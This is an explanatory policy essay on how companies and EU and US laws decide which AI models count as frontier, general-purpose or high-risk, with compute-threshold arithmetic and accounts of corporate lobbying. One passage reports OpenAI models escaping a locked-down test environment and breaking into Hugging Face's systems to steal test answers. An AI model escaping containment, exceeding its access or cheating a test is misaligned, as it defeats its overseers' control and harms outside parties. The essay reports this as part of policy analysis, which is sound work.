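Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, bases its case on who its customers are. Its models are general, and its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) presents them that way, advertising "cutting-edge foundation AI models" for uses including customer support, supply chains and legal analysis. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, counts the framework among twelve published safety policies for frontier AI.

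Most of the policies on that list try to identify abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, that would make a model too dangerous to release without new safeguards. Cohere describes this method but chooses not to base its own approach on it, and concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere (2025) put this more bluntly in its announcement, *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*: "We are not focused on speculative risks".

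Cohere argued that research on AI and biological weapons had looked at access to information but neglected the other steps an attacker would need to take, and had not systematically compared language models with an ordinary internet search. These were reasonable complaints about a young field, but they are better reasons to improve the tests than to skip them, because weak studies can't rule out a danger either.

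Cohere also argued that the same model poses different risks in different settings. In a chart in the framework, it rates the chance of someone using a model to write malware as low in a business, because businesses usually control what their staff do with company systems. It says the ratings would be different for a consumer chatbot. The low rating is plausible for an insurance company's clerks, but Cohere can't see the controls it depends on when customers run the models on their own machines, as many do. Cohere has no access to those customers' data or computing environment and relies on them to do the monitoring.

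The framework's test for releasing a model has a similar gap. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if its evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and calls this its bright line. If a new model matched the old one on bias and following safety instructions but knew far more chemistry, it would pass unless the evaluations included chemistry. The company's chief scientist has the final say on release.

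The same focus on business makes Cohere more demanding about harm from particular uses. The chart's first example is software that summarises résumés for hiring managers. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of discriminatory results as high, and says that at scale the harm could reach whole groups of people. It tests for bias and publishes results. The framework therefore does provide some scrutiny, though it covers hiring discrimination much more closely than pandemic risk.

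Cohere's treatment of private deployments also resembles the general-tool claim, under which the deployer becomes responsible, but Cohere keeps a share of the work by offering customers security guides and joint testing. Google took a firmer position. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported that Google argued in comments to the US government in March 2025 that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

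### "Not a frontier model"

The clearest case of a company using a label to explain a missing safety report involved a general-purpose model. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that its own practice was to publish with each major release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card".

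When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it said the model beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. OpenAI reported on its launch page that paid human graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o, an earlier general model, 80 percent of the time.

These claims don't contradict the spokesperson, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall behind the best of its day. OpenAI also published a system card that same month for o3, a model built for harder reasoning. If o3 was more dangerous in every respect that matters, a separate report on GPT-4.1 might have added little. But readers needed test results to judge whether GPT-4.1 was far enough behind to be safe, and OpenAI gave the label as its reason for not publishing those results in a system card.

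When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported safety scores for it. The model did well on a set of jailbreak attempts written by people, scoring 0.96, but it scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance, where it ranked behind both o3 and the small model GPT-4o-mini. Being less capable than frontier models therefore did not make GPT-4.1 better at resisting misuse. A weaker model may contain less knowledge that could be misused, but these scores don't measure that.

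Ten months after releasing the general-purpose GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the newer model was specialised. It was also far more capable, and SB 53 had come into force in the meantime. OpenAI said it added safeguards because of the model's capability. No public evidence shows how much the law contributed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within a week of that model's release, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, as Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). The framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that a High rating in cybersecurity triggered this requirement, and that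 OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the release complied with the law. OpenAI based its case for exemption on an ability the model had not shown, rather than on the model being for coding, so its argument is similar to the claim that a product is not at the frontier.

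The reply is weak partly because OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Whoever is right about the text, the timing also weakens the reply, because OpenAI published its narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it.

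The other weak point is the evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, along with the judgement of its own experts. Without a defined threshold, it is difficult to show that a model falls below it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said its cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American government's testers saw the model make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. These observations don't prove that the model had crossed a sensible threshold, but they make it hard to defend a confident claim that it had not.

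OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months and thought the records suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. It acknowledged that this monitoring reviewed events only after they happened, so it could not prevent harm as a full set of safeguards would need to. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

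The question of autonomy came back in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from a locked-down test environment. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, wrote that they had reportedly acted on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the highest risk level in its framework, but promised a technical report after a review.

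The incident involved different, stronger models, so it can't settle the February complaint. But OpenAI's exemption for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether the model had an ability that the company could not yet measure well. Within six months, OpenAI's newer models appeared to have that ability.

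## How EU and US rules decide what is in scope

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project centered on long-range autonomy, which the company had no good way to test. Legislators have mostly tried not to rely on abilities that are hard to measure. They base safety duties on the amount of computation a developer used in training, or on the purpose a provider gives for its product, because a company can check either before launch.

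Under the EU AI Act, the computation used to train a model helps determine whether it is general-purpose, while a system's stated purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. A recruitment product built on a large language model can be high-risk while the underlying model is general-purpose, in which case the model's provider and the product's provider each have their own duties.

### How the EU decides whether a model is general-purpose

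The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its model displays "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a number. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list every task that such a model must be able to do, and adopted an indicative test with two parts:

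- The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train the model. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission singled out language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It admitted that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and said it might use benchmarks in future.

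Because the proxy is imperfect, the Commission allows exceptions. Whether a model is general-purpose ultimately depends on whether it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, even if the test gives a different result.

A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the indicative test, because it produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold. But the Commission treats it as outside the rules if transcription is all it can do competently. It also excludes a model that only sharpens images and one that only makes music from written prompts. A model can count as narrow even if it has other abilities, provided it is bad at them. The Commission's example is a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but speech too poor to stay consistent over a brief conversation.

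A broadly capable coding model trained with the same 10²⁴ FLOP does meet the indicative test, because the Commission understands "text" to include code. Its developer could reasonably call coding a narrow task if the model only finished lines a programmer had started typing, but that argument is weak for a model that takes instructions in English, finds faults, explains programs and plans changes across a large codebase. xAI would have had particular trouble making it for Grok Code Fast 1, because the company had written that people could use the model for general chat.

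A small language model may fall below the threshold despite being quite versatile. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives

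6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

which is about three quarters of the threshold. If the developer had used a third more data, about 4.4 trillion tokens, the model would have reached the line. It's hard to believe that this would suddenly make the model more general.

The EU's texts also support different classifications of the small model. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision. In self-supervised training, a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next word. The Commission says that 10²³ FLOP roughly corresponds to a model of that size. But by the approximation above, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, and a model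 nearly four times as large falls short with 3.3 trillion. The small model's developer could therefore cite the compute test to argue that the model is not general-purpose, although the recital suggests that it is. If the model can write, summarise, translate and answer questions competently, the Commission could still call it general-purpose.

The exception for narrow models therefore depends on what a model can do. A developer can't qualify just by training a model "specifically for" a task, the phrase the Commission uses in most of its examples, because in each of those examples the model must also be competent only at narrow tasks. This is a better rule than one based on labels, but the Commission has not said how to test for competence. The developer makes the first assessment, and it knows more about the model than anyone who might challenge the result.

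The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, intends to follow them. The Commission has separate criteria for when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, would have to consider those criteria as well as the compute threshold.

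### When the EU presumes systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties help companies that build products on a model, but they don't amount to a check for catastrophic risk. The duties closest to such a check apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes to present systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

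The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption is in the Act itself, whereas the 10²³ figure comes only from the guidelines. The Commission can still designate a model trained with less compute as presenting systemic risk, and a provider can contest its model's classification. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The claim that a model is "not at the frontier" therefore has some legal meaning in Europe. A provider whose model was trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could argue that the most advanced models are now much more capable.

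Under the EU AI Act, only a general-purpose model can present systemic risk, so a model that can do only narrow tasks is exempt from the systemic-risk duties, however much compute was used to train it. A developer could therefore avoid those duties by claiming that its model is narrow. The exemption makes sense for a weather model, but less so when the narrow task is itself dangerous. Models trained on protein and DNA sequences have made that a practical possibility.

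### How the EU decides whether a use is high-risk

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two situations. In one, the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. In the other, the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as employment and includes software that sorts job applications.

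Article 6(3) lets some of the listed systems out again. Its wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things, which in hiring might look like this:

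1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting applications into a single file format.
2. Improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's job advertisement.
3. Detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, such as an interviewer whose marks have become harsher. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
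4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's certificates.

The first of these is the claim that a product does only one small task, and the other three are versions of the claim that it merely assists a person. All four start from what the provider intends, and the provider itself writes most of the evidence of that intent.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Software that scores applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling them, so its vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling the score preparatory. Because this rule depends on what the system does, it is much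 harder to avoid by changing how the product is described.

Systems that describe a person without obviously scoring them are difficult to classify. A provider could present its résumé-summarising software as preparation for an assessment. But if the summary calls one applicant "inexperienced" and leaves out another's career break, the software has arguably begun to evaluate them. The provider could reasonably believe that the task is preparatory even if the software changes who gets an interview.

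Article 6(3) is also slightly awkward. It gives the absence of significant risk as the reason for the exemption, then says the exemption applies if any one of the four conditions holds. Under a literal reading, a preparatory task would qualify even if it greatly influenced the decision. A regulator would more likely read the conditions in light of the opening words, and I think that would be right, since otherwise those words would have almost no effect.

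A provider might also sell its product as two modules, one that extracts facts from applications and another that ranks the applicants, and claim the exemption for the first. A regulator has grounds to object, because under the Act a system's intended purpose includes its "specific context and conditions of use". A module built to supply data for a ranking is hard to present as clerical software. The provider would have a stronger case if it sold only the extraction module, to employers who read the applications themselves.

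A provider that relies on Article 6(3) classifies its own system. It must document its reasoning before launch and show the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register the system, a duty that lawmakers disputed when they amended the Act in 2026. The Commission can add to the four conditions, and must delete one if reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

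### What the draft guidelines do to the general-tool claim

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these rules. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for comment in May. They are not binding, and the Commission could change the details before adopting them, but the draft contains a direct answer to providers who say their product is a general tool with no particular purpose.

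The Commission would look at all of a provider's materials together, including its instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If these present a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which would make it high-risk. This applies especially where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that can obviously rank job applicants would therefore not avoid high-risk classification by saying nothing about hiring.

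The Commission's draft calls "merely asserting" an exclusion insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, a chatbot's terms of service might forbid employment decisions while its website shows a recruiter using it to draw up shortlists. Under the draft, the terms would not exclude that use. This would greatly weaken Savova's defence of the general-tool claim and the tactic for selling to schools that Yew and colleagues imagined.

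A provider can still stay outside the rules if it clearly and concretely excludes hiring in everything it publishes. A customer who uses the product for hiring is then acting outside its intended purpose, even if the product does the job very well. The high-risk duties may pass to the customer, who has changed the system's purpose. An employer that bought a cheap office assistant may not know this, and the transfer of responsibility does little for a rejected applicant unless the employer finds out and acts on it.

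### Assistance features, safety components and the later dates

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 6(1a) excludes features from the definition of a safety component if they are used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This nearly gives assistive features their own legal category.

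Article 6(1b) limits the exclusion. A system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of Article 6(1a). Software that decides on which floor an empty lift should wait can fairly be called a convenience feature if its failure only makes people wait longer. If the same software could also move the lift while someone was stepping into it, it would be a safety component whatever the provider called it. Because Article 6(1b) depends on the consequences of failure, an engineer can test a provider's claim without working out what the provider intended.

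The exclusion applies to safety components, not to hiring products, which are high-risk because of their listed use. A vendor can't take a candidate-ranking system out of scope by describing it as "user assistance". A smaller amendment, Article 6(1c), excludes products if they need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The same amendments show that lawmakers can write a rule that doesn't depend on the provider's stated purpose. They ban systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards, systems whose design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The provider of a general image generator therefore has to show that its safeguards work, and can't just say that it never intended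 this use. Lawmakers kept the older test of intended purpose for the listed high-risk uses.

They also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses, including hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Until December 2027, hiring vendors have no high-risk duties to avoid by wrongly deciding that their products are not high-risk, so the Act can't yet have produced much evidence of how regulators treat such decisions.

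Some existing products may avoid the Act's requirements for longer. According to the Commission's draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft gives that date as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Who counts as a frontier developer in the United States

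California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which a State Assembly committee summarises in its analysis as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law has no equivalent of the EU's list of sensitive uses.

The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a thousand times its indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

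All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold before it has much revenue therefore has only the lighter duties, while a rich company that has never trained such a model has none.

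SB 53 applies only to "foundation models", which it defines as models that the developer trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's definition depends on what a model can do, but "designed for generality" leaves room to argue about what the developer intended. The developer of a very large coding or scientific model could argue that it designed the model for one field. The other two conditions wouldn't help that developer much if it had started from a general model. Few specialised models are likely to need 10²⁶ operations to train, so the argument may matter more in future than it does now.

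An earlier version of the bill would have applied more widely. According to the California State Assembly (2025), legislators responded to opposition by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The definition of a covered developer became simpler, but it is now slower to correct because legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust it with an annual report of recommendations.

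New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states as having enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

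The distillation clause addressed the tactic that Yew and colleagues expect developers to use to stay below a compute threshold. New York later agreed to amendments that brought RAISE closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording indicates what worried legislators but may not match the current definitions.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to an executive order by President Biden. It contrasts them with the EU's lower thresholds and power to designate smaller models directly. That power matters more as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation.

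### Frontier models that used less computation

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. That is below California's threshold for a "frontier model", so a model can advance the frontier without meeting the state's legal definition.

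Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A figure for the original run alone could therefore make a Claude model look exempt when it is not. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company's figure includes this later training. If so, that figure covers roughly the same training as the statute, and most of the 2026 Claude models appear to fall below California's threshold.

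Kaplan's statement doesn't identify those models. It also doesn't put Anthropic outside the law, because one model above 10²⁶ is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models had used more than that and that several versions of the smaller Opus had used less. If that guess is right, SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for Mythos but not for every version of Opus. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic tested the smaller models less carefully.

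The EU's threshold would probably give a different answer for some of the same models. Nesov's revised guess for one generation of Opus was about 450 billion active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token, and about 60 training tokens for each of them. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the approximation used earlier gives

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such a model would be at about seven times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but still below California's threshold for a frontier model. These figures are one forum commenter's estimates and don't establish the size of any Claude model, but they illustrate how far apart the two laws' thresholds are.

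Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the same models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is on the other side of California's threshold. He follows these numbers closely and had worked from hardware, prices and likely profit margins. So an outsider with only public information would struggle to catch a developer that had misreported its compute.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's technology department to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The department must also aim for simple definitions that let a company know before training begins whether it will be covered. A compute threshold is simple and gives companies that early notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers open their records to someone.

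A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. Nesov estimated that methods new in 2026 might get about three times as much out of each operation. A developer using them could match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train with about 10²⁶, and the law might cover the older model but not its equally capable successor. This could happen even if the developer wasn't trying to avoid the law or thinking about it at all.

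A smaller difference is that California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act's definition mentions only floating-point operations. This would matter if developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic. Neither definition distinguishes high-precision operations from the low-precision ones that newer chips perform quickly, so two developers could report the same total after doing quite different amounts of useful calculation.

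### Proposed replacements for the threshold

One remedy is to lower the threshold and add a test of the company's size. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The lower threshold would cover many models that SB 53 misses, and the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much. But better training methods would make a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ less effective over time.

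Another option is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same, so this measure would detect progress that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could make a model considerably more dangerous at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

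California could also revise its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the aim as covering developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the legislature would then have to act on them.

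In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended a broader plan, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted that recommendation as written, a developer would gain much less from showing that its model was below the frontier, because it would still have to meet the baseline and undergo independent testing.

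## What companies asked European lawmakers to change

Under the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, any system for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or education, was automatically high-risk. The draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. Over the next two and a half years, lawmakers added such rules, along with the Article 6(3) exemptions, which let a provider decide that its hiring or education product is not high-risk. During that time, technology companies sent European officials detailed papers on how the law should treat their products. Campaigners and journalists later obtained some of these papers through freedom of information requests.

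The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then each settle on their own version, and the three institutions negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Companies lobbied throughout this process for the AI Act, and again when the EU reopened it in 2025.

### Whether a tool without a purpose can be high-risk

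*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose systems because "only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for providers of these systems. The duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and providers would have checked their own compliance. Some governments still argued that the Act should not cover general-purpose systems at all.

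Google opposed the French plan. In a July 2022 paper quoted by Schyns, the company told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the Act's rules, such as those on data governance and transparency, "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had already argued that the companies adapting a general model to a sensitive task should be the ones to comply. She spoke alongside two of the members of Parliament (MEPs) negotiating the Act, at a conference that Google sponsored.

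That autumn, Microsoft gave a reason for the same position in an open letter to the Czech government, which had taken over the chair from France. The company wrote that a provider could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose of a general purpose tool".

This is partly right, because the high-risk rules tell a provider to judge risks by the system's intended purpose. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications can measure how often it wrongly rejects women or older applicants, but a firm whose model might sort applications, grade essays or summarise police reports can't run every such test in advance. Still, a provider can protect a model against cyberattacks or document its training data without knowing who will use it.

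Even MEPs who broadly agreed with the companies recognised that the original providers of general-purpose systems could meet some of the requirements. The liberal Renew group proposed that these providers should comply with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. Microsoft's claim that providers could meet none of the requirements therefore went too far. The Greens and the Left took the opposite view to the companies and proposed that a system should be high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate".

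The companies' position also affected smaller firms that build products on general models. If the model's provider has no duties, the firm that adapts the model has to meet the high-risk requirements alone, perhaps without access to the training data. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who led an association of small digital firms, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against rules for general-purpose AI. The association advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for them. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, signed the letter and said it had consulted its start-up members in forming its position.

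The US government sent European officials an unofficial paper making a similar argument. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the paper's warning that compliance would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because suppliers may know little about how others later use their systems. The wording resembles Google's from two months earlier, but anyone who accepted Microsoft's argument about purpose might have written something similar.

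### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

OpenAI made the most detailed case, in a seven-page white paper it sent to Commission and Council officials about two months before it launched ChatGPT. Its main products at the time were the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E. TIME published the full text in June 2023 with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

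OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though it conceded that customers could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. This is the general-tool claim, but OpenAI did not leave all the responsibility with its customers. It said its own controls included extra scrutiny for products in fields such as law, medicine and finance. For example, it would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but might support one who wanted suggested text for a job advertisement. OpenAI could enforce such rules because customers used GPT-3 through an online interface that let the company review sign-ups and detect abuse, so the same defence would not work for a model that customers download and run themselves.

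OpenAI objected mainly to two clauses in the French draft. The first exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The second withdrew that exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A company could therefore keep the exemption by not studying misuse, since a company that did would find some and have sufficient reasons. OpenAI warned that the draft could encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks".

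The objection to the drafting is a good one. OpenAI proposed replacing the second clause with two further conditions. To be exempt, a provider would have to exclude high-risk uses, periodically assess how people might misuse the system, and take reasonable measures against the risks it found. On paper, this is stricter than the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which require only the exclusion.

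Lawmakers could have removed the incentive for providers to stay ignorant by asking what a competent provider ought to have known. OpenAI's proposal would instead have let companies use misuse testing to avoid the high-risk duties. The white paper named nobody outside the company to judge whether the testing was adequate or the measures reasonable. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that the message was basically "trust us to self-regulate".

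OpenAI also wanted some assistive products left off the high-risk list. The draft listed "advertising vacancies" as part of recruitment, and one OpenAI customer was using GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. OpenAI argued that this system "supports the human decision maker as an assistant", because a person reviewed and finalised the text and the AI did not control where it appeared. It made the same case for software that drafts exam questions for people to select and edit. The risk in both examples is fairly low, although a badly worded advertisement can discourage some people from applying.

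OpenAI's suggested legal wording went further than these examples. In its explanation, the company agreed that a hiring system should be high-risk if employers used it to make decisions or relied on it "as a primary input". But its proposed text covered only systems intended "to make decisions" about whether people were suitable for employment, and did not mention primary inputs. A vendor whose software scored applicants for a recruiter could have argued that the recruiter made the decision. That argument might have failed, because OpenAI's text listed screening and filtering applications as examples, but it would have been easier to make than under the original draft.

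OpenAI made two other requests about its own operations. A parliamentary committee report had proposed classifying systems as high-risk if they write text that people could mistake for a human's. OpenAI replied that this could cover GPT-3 and DALL·E, and that the Act's separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content were enough. It also asked that providers be allowed to make safety improvements without a new formal assessment each time. If a provider later had reason to think such a change had harmed people, it would have to reverse the change and have it assessed before trying again. With that condition, the request is reasonable, because a slow approval process could leave a known fault in use for longer.

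Besides asking for lighter rules, the white paper supported a fast procedure for adding uses to the high-risk list, since OpenAI expected new dangerous ones to emerge. It also supported a procedure for removing uses that turned out to be safe.

Perrigo contrasted these requests with the public calls for regulation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A company can want AI laws in general and still object to the category that a draft puts it in. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for the overview, that it had commented on the draft based on its experience of deploying GPT-3 safely, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It did not deny making the requests. According to a Commission record of a meeting in June 2022, three months before the white paper, OpenAI's staff were worried that more systems would become high-risk by default. A Commission official who spoke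 anonymously said the staff did not explicitly ask for lighter rules at that meeting or say what rules they would prefer.

### The 2023 papers on foundation models

ChatGPT's success made general-purpose AI a much larger political issue. The Council had agreed in December 2022 that some high-risk requirements should apply to such systems, but left the Commission to settle the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that in March 2023 the two MEPs leading Parliament's work proposed high-risk status for systems that write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all". By June, Parliament had moved to a separate category, foundation models, with its own requirements but no automatic high-risk status. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

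Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's but still wanted changes. It sent its proposals to EU governments in September 2023 in a paper titled *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Two of the proposals concerned only a few words each.

Microsoft's first request was to define foundation models as those "intended to be" adapted and built into a range of other products. Parliament had largely followed a Stanford University definition, which covered models that developers *can* adapt in this way. Under Microsoft's wording, a company could have argued that a very capable model fell outside the rules because it had trained the model for one product of its own. Microsoft said it wanted to avoid confusing models with applications. That is a reasonable aim, but a definition can separate the two without mentioning intent.

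Second, Microsoft asked lawmakers to limit the duty to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks to "identified" risks. It argued that many of a model's specific uses are foreseeable only to the company deploying it, not to the provider. Microsoft did say that providers should make significant efforts to reduce the risks they knew about, but the amendment would have given them an incentive not to look for others, because identifying more risks would have added to their duties. OpenAI had warned officials about this incentive a year earlier.

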